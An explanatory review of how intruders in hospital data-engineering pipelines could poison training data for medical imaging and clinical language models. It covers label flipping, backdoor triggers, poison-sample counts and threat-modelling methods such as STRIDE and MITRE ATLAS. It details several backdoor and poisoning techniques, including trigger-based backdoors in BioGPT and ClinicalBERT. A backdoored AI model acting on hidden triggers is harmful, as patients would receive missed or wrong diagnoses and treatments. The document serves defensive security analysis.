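# Software compromise as a route to data poisoning in medical machine learning pipelines

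## How a software compromise becomes poisoned training data

A medical machine learning model learns from patient records. A model that reads chest X-rays, for example, adjusts its internal numbers over many thousands of images, each paired with a diagnosis, until it can predict the diagnosis for a new image. Data poisoning means deliberately altering these training data so that the model behaves wrongly. Much of the research on it concerns attackers who add bad examples to a dataset with many contributors. Hospital images and reports, however, usually pass through a chain of programs that copy, convert, anonymise and label them, and anyone who controls one of those programs can change the training data without contributing a record.

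In November 2025 the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 health organisations, listed model poisoning and data corruption among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices that need dedicated defences, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

### From the scanner to the training set

Suppose a hospital network wants to train a chest-radiograph classifier on 1,000,000 of its own images. The data engineering stage consists of the programs that collect, convert, clean, de-identify, label, split and store the data before training starts. Two well-documented examples are the pipelines behind MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of 377,110 chest radiographs from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and ImageVU, the research imaging archive of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. ImageVU takes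 CT, MR and PET scans instead of radiographs, but its pipeline is much the same.

The scanner sends each image to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive that radiologists read from. The image is sent using DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. Each DICOM file contains the pixels and a header of structured metadata. An integration engine, software that routes and translates messages between hospital systems, then passes images and reports to research systems.

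*Secondary use of radiological imaging data* (Smith, Ramadass and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at Vanderbilt in which a router copies incoming scans to a research PACS, and a background job later moves the copies to cloud storage. If the storage already holds a version of a session, the system downloads it, merges in the new files and uploads the result. The account that runs this job presumably needs permission to replace archived scans. Broad access can also arise by accident. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* describes a hospital archive that offered no way to extract headers alone, so a pipeline built around header data had to pull complete files, including pixels.

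De-identification comes next. In *MIMIC-CXR Database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm that searches each Boston image for printed text and covers any that might identify the patient with a black box. They also gave patients and studies random numbers, shifted the dates and replaced identifying words in the reports with underscores. Smith and colleagues run two automatic passes, then add a manual check for leftover identifiers only when the data go to outside investigators or leave under a sharing agreement. An in-house project may therefore train on images that nobody has looked at since they left the clinic.

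Format conversion turns the DICOM files into images that ordinary software can read. To make the JPG version of the Boston dataset, Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, 2024) extracted the pixels with the open-source library pydicom, rescaled them to the range 0 to 255, inverted them where a header field indicated it, stretched the contrast and saved the result.

The labels come from the radiologists' written reports, because diagnosing a million images again would be impractical. Custom code extracts each report's "impression" section, or its "findings" section if there is no impression, and a rule-based tool, CheXpert, searches the text for mentions of each abnormality. It classifies each mention as positive, uncertain or negative. If a report mentions an abnormality more than once, a positive mention overrides an uncertain one, which overrides a negative one. The output is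 one table with a row per study. MIMIC-CXR averages about 1.7 images per study, so at that ratio the labels for the network's million images would come from roughly 600,000 reports and sit in a single table.

Newer projects use a language model to read the reports. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), GPT-4o extracts abnormal findings from the reports of 13,735 radiograph studies. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), GPT-5.4, accessed through a Microsoft cloud service, re-reads the reports of a public chest CT collection to check the collection's existing labels. The labels then depend on a prompt, a remote model and a cloud account as well as the hospital's own code.

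Finally, a script assigns each image to the training set, the validation set (used for tuning), or the test set (used to evaluate the finished model), and writes all three sets to storage. An orchestrator such as Apache Airflow starts each step in turn. Each step runs under a service account, which is a program's identity with its own permissions.

### What an attacker wants from poisoned data

The current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning by aim. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance, so the network's classifier would miss both pneumonia and collapsed lungs. This usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction only for a small number of chosen cases. A backdoor attack trains the model to err only when its input contains a trigger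 chosen by the attacker. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the wrong label.

In computer security, where the term is older, a "backdoor" is hidden access or a hidden function in a program or device. A model backdoor is a learned behaviour stored across the model's parameters, with no malicious code for a virus scanner to find. An attacker might well use a software backdoor to plant a model backdoor.

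A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the software should prevent. Malware is software that works against the interests of the person running it. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a computer or cloud account than its owner granted.

### Contributing samples and controlling the code

A hospital's code *T* turns its raw records *D* into a clean training set, *T*(*D*). An attacker who can only contribute samples adds a small batch *P*, and the model trains on *T*(*D* ∪ *P*). The records in *D* stay unchanged, and *P* must pass whatever checks *T* makes. An attacker who controls the code replaces *T* with *T′*, and the model trains on *T′*(*D*). Because *T′* can generate *P* itself, this attacker can do everything the contributor can.

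The additions matter more. *T′* can change the labels of existing records, which researchers often assume an attacker cannot do. According to NIST, an attacker who controls labels can carry out targeted poisoning simply by inserting mislabelled samples, so most studies of targeted poisoning address the harder case in which the attacker has no control over labels. *T′* can also drop records, move them between the training and test sets, or alter the test set itself. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes a scenario in which poisoned test data let an inaccurate model pass its checks. If a component writes its own logs, an attacker who controls it can also falsify them to show a normal run.

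A hand-labelled test set helps only partly. For MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a single radiologist annotated the test reports, so their labels did not come from the automatic labeller, but the matching images still went through the same converter as all the others.

Each poisoned sample adds work for a contributor, who has to create accounts and avoid moderators. The person who controls *T′* can alter 100,000 images with about as much work as 100, but altering more images raises the chance that somebody notices.

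The intruder still cannot choose *T′* freely. In a real pipeline, *T* is a series of programs, and compromising one of them changes only that program's step. A converter processes pixels and may never handle labels, while the label extractor reads reports and doesn't need access to the images. To get from one program to the other, the intruder needs either a shared account with too many rights or some privilege escalation. The originals in the clinical PACS also stay clean unless the intruder reaches those too, so the defender has clean copies to compare against.

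### Records, labels, selection and transformation code

The most direct way to poison the data is to alter the records themselves. Malware on the network's research archive could replace a radiograph of a collapsed lung with another patient's normal one and leave the report unchanged, so that the model learns to associate the diagnosis with a normal image. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a study of DICOM services reachable from the open internet, includes falsified, deleted and replaced records in its threat model. It assumes that records are exposed to such tampering wherever a service fails to enforce authorization.

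An attacker can change labels without access to the images. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) used 26,684 chest radiographs and changed "pneumonia" to "no finding" for some of the patients in one group at a time, defined by sex, age or both. They altered the training and validation labels but left the test sets unchanged. The models missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, while overall performance held up. Among the age groups with enough data to judge, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable.

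This was a laboratory demonstration on the researchers' own copy of a public dataset. They argue that an intruder could do the same after curation, and that the errors could pass for the ordinary mistakes of automatic labelling. They call the attack "undetectable", but this applies only to the overall score. Their proposed measure finds the damaged group by comparing its error rate with everyone's, so a hospital that breaks down its results by age and sex has a fair chance of seeing the attack if the test labels are sound. An attacker with *T′* may be able to corrupt those labels.

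Tampering with how records are selected is harder to detect, because every record that remains is still true. OpenSSF describes an intruder, often an insider, who edits a configuration file to change a 50/50 mix of two data sources to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully curated one, while each item still passes validation. In the chest-radiograph network, the same edit might favour outlying clinics with older scanners and less detailed reports over the teaching hospital.

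Missing records rarely look suspicious either, because pipelines routinely lose them. Vanderbilt's archive has gaps from scanner outages and network faults. In MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a study that the labeller cannot label has no row in the table. The CT project that used GPT-5.4 excluded reports that the cloud provider's content-safety filter had blocked.

An attacker could also alter the transformation code that turns reports into labels. For example, a report might mention "possible pneumonia". MIMIC-CXR-JPG records such a finding as uncertain. Kulkarni and colleagues counted uncertain labels as negative when they used that dataset for outside testing, while *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* counts uncertain findings as present. All three choices are legitimate, and each is a small rule in a script or a prompt. An attacker who quietly switched the rule for pneumonia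 would relabel every patient with such a report without editing the report itself. If the hospital corrected the label table and ran the pipeline again, the altered code would produce the same wrong labels.

Compromised code can also help an attacker plant a backdoor in a model. NIST notes that such an attack needs control of data both during training, to teach the model the trigger, and after deployment, to present the trigger. Hospitals have good reason to prepare live images with the same conversion code they used for the training images. If they do, a single compromised converter could alter the data at both stages.

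### The break-in before the poisoning

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) want defenders to plan for an ordinary break-in followed by an attack on the model. They modelled a healthcare system that develops its own models and identified 18 threats to its machine learning parts. Ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping or denial of service, and eight were adversarial, meaning that they target the model or the data it learns from. For the data engineering stage, the paper lists software backdoors, privilege escalation, malware and software vulnerabilities as the routes to data poisoning.

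Jaal and Bahsi write that conventional attacks may be a precondition for adversarial ones "in most attack campaigns". "Most" is their judgement, since the paper counts no campaigns. They validated their work by surveying four experts, who agreed that the threats were relevant. One expert wanted more on privilege escalation, and they answered that it is not specific to machine learning but might deserve another look. For a hospital pipeline, though, the argument hardly needs a count, because outsiders have no form for uploading radiographs. Unless the archive is open to the internet or the attacker is an employee who already has access, the attacker has to compromise something first.

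*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) splits each attack path into preconditions, execution and impact, and counts execution only once the preconditions hold. Its case study is a hospital assistant built on a language model, but the same scheme applies to the radiograph network. There, the precondition is control of a component such as the label extractor, the execution is the changed label, and the impact is a missed pneumonia. A defender who blocks the precondition stops that path even if they cannot recognise a poisoned label.

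Few people work on both software compromise and data poisoning. Jaal and Bahsi describe a considerable gap between machine learning experts and security experts, and Nagaraja and Bahsi found in 2026 that most studies still examine one type of threat in isolation. NIST makes a similar division, leaving attacks on the platforms beneath AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. It lists "source code control" as an attacker capability separate from "training data control", but defines it as modifying the code of the learning algorithm or its third-party libraries. Control of a hospital's label-extraction script doesn't fit either category very well.

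Research on defences makes a similar distinction. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) define poisoning as gaining access to a dataset and manipulating it, which is broad enough to cover an intruder. They add that their method will not stop an attacker who injects code into the training procedure.

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) shows how much can depend on the choice. The paper measures the smallest share of poisoned inputs from which a model learns a backdoor, then tunes training settings to raise that share three- to fivefold. It assumes an attacker who controls part of the training data, collected from many users, and it excludes attacks on the supply chain and the training infrastructure. Within those limits the result is useful, because a contributor who needs three times as many poisoned samples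 needs roughly three times the resources. An intruder in the hospital's label extractor, however, would only have to change one number to poison the additional samples.

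## How few altered records can change a medical model

The fewer records an intruder alters, the less likely anyone is to notice, so defenders need checks sensitive enough to catch the smallest change that still works. Researchers measure the size of the change as either the number of altered records or their share of the training set, known as the poisoning rate. For a backdoor attack, they also report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's answer. They report accuracy on ordinary inputs as well, to show whether a routine test would reveal the damage.

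### Images and health records

A CT scanner measures how much radiation the body absorbs from many angles, and software reconstructs images from these measurements. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, a paper from the 2024 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, Yang, Chen and colleagues hid a trigger in the raw measurements. They trained a standard VGG network to recognise COVID-19 from the scans of 104 patients with the disease and 56 without. A clean model was right 99.83% of the time. The backdoored model was right on 99.18% of ordinary scans and gave the attacker's answer on 98.38% of triggered ones.

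The trigger barely changed the reconstructed images. A plain patch in the measurements worked about as well but spoiled the images, so a radiologist would probably have noticed it. The attack's success rate rose sharply with the trigger's strength, from 2.7% at a tenth of the recommended strength to 97.86% at three tenths.

Yang and colleagues don't say how many training scans they poisoned, which is a large gap for defenders. They also split the data by image rather than by patient, so images from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, which may explain some of the near-perfect accuracy.

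An attacker may need to alter only a few records when the training set is small. A hospital with few labelled images might adapt a foundation model, a large model already trained by someone else on broad data. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in this setting, using 32 images per class from six radiology and pathology datasets and a poisoning rate of 5%. In a task with two classes, the attacker would alter about three of the 64 training images.

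In *SoK* (2024), researchers used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, to predict from a patient's first 48 hours whether the patient would survive. Their trigger was a slight shift in selected measurements. With 1% of the records poisoned, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, gave the attacker's chosen prediction for 94.05% of patients whose records contained the trigger, and its accuracy on other patients hardly changed. The dataset covers 49,785 admissions, so 1% is at most about 500 records.

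*Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) reports success rates of 97 to 100% on the same kind of prediction with a fairly strong trigger. Success rose with both the strength of the trigger and the share of poisoned records. A network that processes the record as a sequence resisted the attack better than two simpler models. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) then used the pattern of missing values as the trigger, which hides it well because hospital records have many gaps.

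*BadCLM* (2024) attacked ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text. The compromised model predicted survival for 90.3% of patients who had died and whose records contained the attack's trigger, while it classified 89.5% of ordinary cases correctly. The reverse attack, which made the model predict death for patients who had survived, succeeded just as often.

### Language models

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, on 65,000 de-identified Mayo Clinic notes about breast cancer. They used a second language model to write the poisoned examples, which were fluent answers containing a treatment that the attacker wanted to promote. After training on these examples, BioGPT recommended treating diarrhoea with mesna, a drug that protects the bladder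 during chemotherapy, instead of loperamide, the correct answer.

The poisoned models used the planted terms far more often than the clean ones. But Das and colleagues don't report the number or share of poisoned examples, so their study shows that the attack is possible but not how few poisoned examples it needs. Their claim that standard measures could hardly distinguish poisoned answers from clean ones holds for fluency, but not for overlap with the correct answers. That score fell from 1.00 to 0.73 in the model fine-tuned on Mayo notes, so a hospital with a set of reference answers would have had a warning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, from October 2025, compares poisoned fine-tuning with attacks through the prompt.

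According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a language model's training data, harmful answers increased by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, describes the attacks as aimed at chosen medical topics. The 4.8% is an overall increase in harmful answers, so it isn't comparable with the success rate of a backdoor that works nine times out of ten. A share of 0.001% can still be a lot of text, since it amounts to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a collection of 100 billion.

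The most careful study of how many poisoned documents an attack needs is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used more text for the larger models, as is usual, so the main training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added to each set 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish.

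The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models then produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference, but the attack worked about as well on both.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where the model stays the same size and only the amount of clean data changes. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. In a similar experiment, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to answer harmful requests after a trigger, and again the amount of clean data made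 little difference. In the formula they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the training set, so it barely rises as the training set grows.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the model is trained. With GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, raised the number needed from 20 to 90. This fits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's finding that training settings can raise the number severalfold. The order of the examples also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples eventually removed the backdoor. The attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training, and a hospital that shuffles its training data, as is common, spreads them this way unknowingly.

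Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Producing gibberish is very different from convincingly missing a tumour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training to correct the behaviour removed much or nearly all of the effect.

### Whether the count or the share matters

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to medicine as a whole in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. From a review of 41 studies, they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of dataset size, typically with success rates of 60% or more. In their opening example, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of one million (0.025%), and the resulting radiology model misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups for years before anyone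 finds out.

They acknowledge that that case is invented. They ran no attacks and based their estimates of detection time on expert judgement. They also constructed eight more detailed scenarios and rated their confidence in each.

| What the attacker alters | Amount | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Images entering a pneumonia model through the hospital archive | 250–300 in a million | Medium |
| Feedback used to tune a clinical language model | 100–200 in 1,000–5,000 | Medium |
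| Feedback to a program that schedules operating rooms | Not stated | Medium |
| Updates to a cancer model that hospitals train jointly | One hospital in 20–50 | Medium |
| Visits by fake patients with scripted histories | 200–500 people | Low |
| Past decisions on organ transplants | 500–1,000 in over 100,000 | Low |
| Past records of triage in a crisis | 300–500 | Low |
| Training data at a vendor of medical foundation models | 1,000–2,000 | Medium |

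Most of these scenarios take the number of poisoned samples from published experiments and apply it to a hospital. For images, there is little evidence to support this. Abtahi and colleagues write that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned samples to compromise an image classifier, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite only the 2019 journal version of the first backdoor paper, by Gu and colleagues. Souly and colleagues describe their own 2025 work as the first to show that the number stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

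The summary table in Abtahi and colleagues also has problems in its entries for language models. It lists models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters with datasets of 1 million to 100 million tokens, but Souly and colleagues trained models in the same size range on thousands of times more text.

Newer image experiments don't establish whether an attack's success depends on the number of altered images or their share of the dataset. *BAPLe++* keeps the poisoning rate at 5%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares rates of 5, 10 and 20%, with a small white square as the trigger. In a dataset of fixed size, the number and the share rise together, so their effects can't be separated. To separate them, a researcher would have to keep the same altered images while adding more clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

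Abtahi and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned samples should matter because a model usually goes through its training data several times. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Over three to five epochs, 250 poisoned samples would expose the model to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times, which they say is enough to embed it however much clean data there is.

Repetition may let an attacker use fewer distinct images, but it can't explain why extra clean data fail to dilute them, because the clean images repeat too. With *k* poisoned images, *n* clean ones and *E* epochs, the model sees poisoned images *kE* times and clean ones *nE* times, so the ratio stays at *k*/*n* however long training lasts. In the million-image example, the model sees poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times and clean ones 3 to 5 million times. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used a single epoch,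 so the model saw each example only once, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data.

A more likely explanation is that the clean data contain almost no information about the trigger. If an odd phrase appears only in poisoned documents, training on another billion tokens of ordinary text does little to make the model unlearn what follows it. The same should hold for an artificial mark that appears only in poisoned radiographs. The language-model result probably applies reasonably well to that kind of backdoor, although the exact number may not.

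That result applies less well to the lung-cancer scenario if the attacker wants the model to fail for a whole group of patients. The poisoned images then have no artificial feature that sets them apart. Every correctly labelled cancer from the same group counteracts them, so more clean data should weaken the attack. If the million images include 10,000 cancers from that group, the 250 altered ones are 2.5% of them. It is not known whether 250 would be enough, but the share within the group seems a better guide here than the count.

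Defenders can't choose which attack they face, so it would be unwise to rely on a large dataset for protection, and sensible to plan for a few hundred altered images. Random spot checks are poor at finding so few. If 250 images in a million were altered, a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one. A 95% chance would require checking about 12,000, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the altered image.

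### When the class is rare

A few altered records can make up a large share of a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) gives an example from outside medicine, using a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. Cars made up 84.4% of about 9,600 recordings and trucks only 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. The model then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

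Dahme then tried a backdoor, adding a small white square to the picture-like representation of each relabelled sound. The model misclassified 94.87% of truck sounds both with and without the square, so the trigger was redundant.

A backdoored model must learn to classify a truck with the mark as a car and a truck without it as a truck. It learns the second from clean examples. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so relabelling 48 of them corrupted 26% of the class. According to Dahme, too few clean examples remained for the model to learn to recognise trucks reliably, and the backdoor attack became plain label flipping.

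The mechanism is plausible, but the numbers need checking. At the highest poisoning rate, Dahme reports 192 relabelled trucks, which is more than the training set contained. It is also odd that accuracy stayed flat. If the clean model recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about two and a half percentage points. The clean model may already have mistaken many trucks for something other than cars, in which case the attack did less damage than it seems to have done. The test was also small, since 94.87% is what 37 out of 39 trucks would give.

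Medical data have the same imbalance, often more extreme, because most patients don't have any given serious disease. Suppose a finding appears in 1,000 of the network's million radiographs. An attacker who relabels 250 of them as normal changes only 0.025% of the dataset but removes a quarter of the examples of that finding. An attacker can also add false examples to the rare class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* gives the contaminated share of the class as *p*/(*q* + *p*), where *q* is the class's original share of the dataset and *p* is the share the attacker adds. Adding 250 normal images to the same class of 1,000 would therefore make 20% of its examples false.

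Either change would barely affect overall accuracy. If the model gets worse on only one class, accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share of the test set. If a finding appears in one of every thousand test images, a model that misses every case loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

An intruder also needs less access for label flipping than for a backdoor, because controlling the label extractor is enough. But label flipping is easier to detect, because the model fails on ordinary patients with the disease. A test set with correct labels will show the failure if the hospital scores each finding separately. For rare findings, the test set needs enough positive cases to distinguish a real failure from chance.

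## Mapping the pipeline and its trust boundaries

Before a hospital can secure a pipeline, somebody has to draw it and list what could go wrong at each part. Security engineers call this threat modelling. They usually draw a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. An entity is a person or outside system, such as a radiologist or a cloud service. A process is a program that does something to data, such as the label extractor. A data store holds data, and a data flow carries data from one element to another. Lines across the diagram mark trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts of the system that have different owners or rights.

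Many teams make the list using STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six types of threat, and the table below gives an example of each from the chest-radiograph network. The last column follows *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (Jaal, 2024), the master's thesis on which the case study by Jaal and Bahsi is based.

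| Threat | Example | Elements at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | An intruder's program poses as the label extractor and sends its own labels | Entities, processes |
| Tampering: changing data or code | Malware swaps two patients' images | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation: denying an action | An intruder deletes the log entry for an edited label | Entities, processes, stores |
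| Information disclosure | An intruder copies reports before de-identification | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | A flood of requests stops the archive from accepting scans | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | The converter's account gains the right to edit labels | Processes |

Data poisoning usually falls under tampering in STRIDE, which has no separate category for it. Spoofing can also lead to poisoning, and repudiation can hide it.

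### A healthcare system as a diagram

Jaal and Bahsi drew a diagram of a system that monitors patients at home. It has two entities (patients and medical staff), ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. Five of the processes are on the patient's side: three sensors, a controller for them and a smartphone app. A sixth, the central healthcare system, moves records in and out of a central database and supplies raw data for machine learning. The other four are data engineering, model training, model tuning and performance monitoring. The second data store, the model registry, holds the finished models.

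Data engineering is a single process that cleans and labels raw data, then sends labelled data to both model training and performance monitoring, which uses them to check the model in service. Jaal considers the two outgoing flows separately and expects tampering with the monitoring data to cause mainly wasted retraining. Tampering with both seems much more serious, because the poisoned model could then pass its checks.

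Jaal goes through all six STRIDE types for data engineering:

- **Spoofing:** an attacker who poses as the process can send false training data onwards, or receive the raw data meant for it.
- **Tampering:** an attacker can alter the data directly, or control a software library that the process uses and run malicious code through it.
- **Repudiation:** an attacker who hides the changes makes the source of a faulty model harder to find.
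- **Information disclosure:** the process handles identifiable patient data, which an attacker could steal.
- **Denial of service:** this matters less, because the process runs only when engineers are preparing data.
- **Elevation of privilege:** extra rights make the other attacks more efficient.

The final list includes only data poisoning and loss of confidentiality as threats to data engineering. Elevation of privilege appears as a route to poisoning rather than as a separate threat.

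The full list has 18 entries but only 11 distinct threats, because some recur at several elements. If an attacker alters medical records in the central healthcare system, Jaal calls this a "data trustworthiness" threat and classes it as conventional. If the attacker alters the same records during data engineering, Jaal calls it "data poisoning" and classes it as specific to machine learning. The model learns from the same false record either way, so a hospital that searched the list only for "poisoning" would overlook an earlier point of entry.

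Jaal and Bahsi only identify threats, leaving ranking and countermeasures to future work, and they ran no attacks. They drew the four experts who reviewed the list from their own professional networks, and two of those experts noted that it omitted malicious insiders. Jaal's conclusion that the work found every relevant threat specific to AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for it.

### How finely to divide data engineering

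An analyst can apply STRIDE to a diagram in two ways. In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst considers which threats apply to each element. STRIDE-per-interaction covers only data flows that cross a trust boundary, which saves work on large systems. Jaal and Bahsi chose the per-element method because their system is fairly small. But they also skip any element that doesn't interact across a boundary, so the result still depends heavily on where the boundaries are.

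The map also depends on the level of detail. Jaal and Bahsi note that an analyst could split data engineering into several processes and add a store for raw data. They also mention that human labellers would give attackers another way in. They kept data engineering as one process for simplicity, and all four experts accepted this. That is a reasonable choice for a diagram of a whole healthcare system.

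A single process is too coarse for someone securing the pipeline itself, because it leaves the analyst with only six questions, one for each STRIDE threat type. The radiograph network's data engineering stage could instead appear as six processes (the integration engine, de-identification program, converter, label extractor, split script and orchestrator) and two stores (the research archive and the training-set storage). Six threat types apply to each process and four to each store, which makes 44 questions before counting any data flows.

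The extra questions matter because the programs can do different kinds of damage. Drawing them as a single process hides the difference between a compromised converter, which changes pixels, and a compromised label extractor, which changes diagnoses. It also hides the handovers between programs. A sensible rule is to separate two steps if they run under different accounts, if different people can edit them, or if they can change different things. Rescaling and contrast stretching in the same conversion script can stay together.

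### What a trusted network hides

Jaal and Bahsi drew six trust zones, three of them for machine learning: data engineering, model development and model operation. They put a boundary between data engineering and training because different teams may run them and because labelled data are an attractive target. They put none between training and tuning because they assumed that the organisation's procedures can protect the model as it moves between those stages.

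Some of the other assumptions are more debatable. Jaal puts the patient and the smartphone in one trusted zone, partly because phone theft and malware seem unlikely. That may be fair for a study of machine learning, but the analysis leaves out contacts within a zone, so an assumption about trust can exclude a threat before anyone has assessed it.

If the hospital drew only one boundary, around its own network, and trusted everything inside, the central healthcare system would stay in the analysis under Jaal and Bahsi's rule because patients' phones connect to it from outside. Data engineering, training, tuning, monitoring and the model registry would drop out because they exchange data only with other internal systems. This would remove 16 of the 18 entries in Jaal's list, including both for data poisoning. In the radiograph network, the analyst would examine the external connections but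 not check whether the converter's account can edit labels.

Microsoft's guidance recommends nearly the opposite. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell analysts to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its provider. They include the data stores and the computers that host them in the system under review. In one example, a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website through a flaw in how it handles database queries and alters the data, and the company cannot tell.

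The guidance was written largely for public datasets, but a hospital's research archive could serve the same role as the website. Marshall and colleagues also suggest questions for a security review, including how the team would know if someone had tampered with the data, whether it could trace a bad record to the point where it entered the dataset, and whether it could return to an earlier version of the model. A team that trusts its internal network has little reason to ask these questions.

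### Starting from assets or from attackers

A team can also begin with the assets it wants to protect. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents a method for this called STRIDE-AI. For each asset, such as the labelled data or the pre-processing code, the analyst asks how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that violation.

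The worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants cryptographically sign the sensor readings, which stops an attacker from inserting readings from elsewhere. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so an attacker there could flip labels without invalidating any signatures. The same would be true of radiographs, because a signature from the scanner could show that nobody had altered the image but would not cover the diagnosis, which comes from a separate report.

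For raw data, at the start of the pipeline, STRIDE-AI lists spoofing, disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege as threats. It oddly omits tampering, even though Mauri and Damiani describe an attack that modifies raw data. A hospital that followed their table literally could leave altered radiographs in the archive off its list of threats. Separately, Jaal and Bahsi object that the link between the threats and the data flow diagram is unclear.

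Unlike the healthcare study, STRIDE-AI ranks threats. It uses DREAD, which averages each threat's scores from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the solar plants' training data scored 4.4, a medium risk, with 7 for damage but only 2 for affected users. Tampering with the training data of a model that reads every chest radiograph in a hospital network would presumably score much higher for affected users. Mauri and Damiani warn that the scores are subjective and recommend DREAD only for quick preliminary assessments.

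*ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organised by the attacker's aims and methods. It is maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as initial access or privilege escalation, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the catalogue now has monthly releases, so a threat list copied from it needs regular updating.

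MITRE's current entry for training data poisoning covers adding, removing and changing samples as well as altering labels. MITRE states that attackers may do this directly "after gaining access to a training pipeline". An analyst can use the catalogue to build a full attack path in which an attacker gains a foothold through a malicious package or stolen account, spreads from one system to another (lateral movement) until they reach the training pipeline, and then poisons the data. Its *Data* entry describes an attacker who changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces for a private dataset.

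MITRE rates training data poisoning "Realized," the maturity level it uses for techniques seen in real attacks. But the rating covers all kinds of AI systems and all routes of poisoning, so it is not evidence that anyone has broken into a hospital's systems and poisoned its data.

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) maps ATLAS techniques to three groups of pipeline stages. It places privilege escalation, phishing and the abuse of valid accounts under "Design and Setup", and poisoning under "Model Development and Evaluation". This grouping is reasonable, but it separates the break-in from the poisoning it can enable. If a hospital assigned one group to its IT department and the other to its data scientists, nobody might be responsible for the path between them. The survey does note that attack paths can cross between groups.

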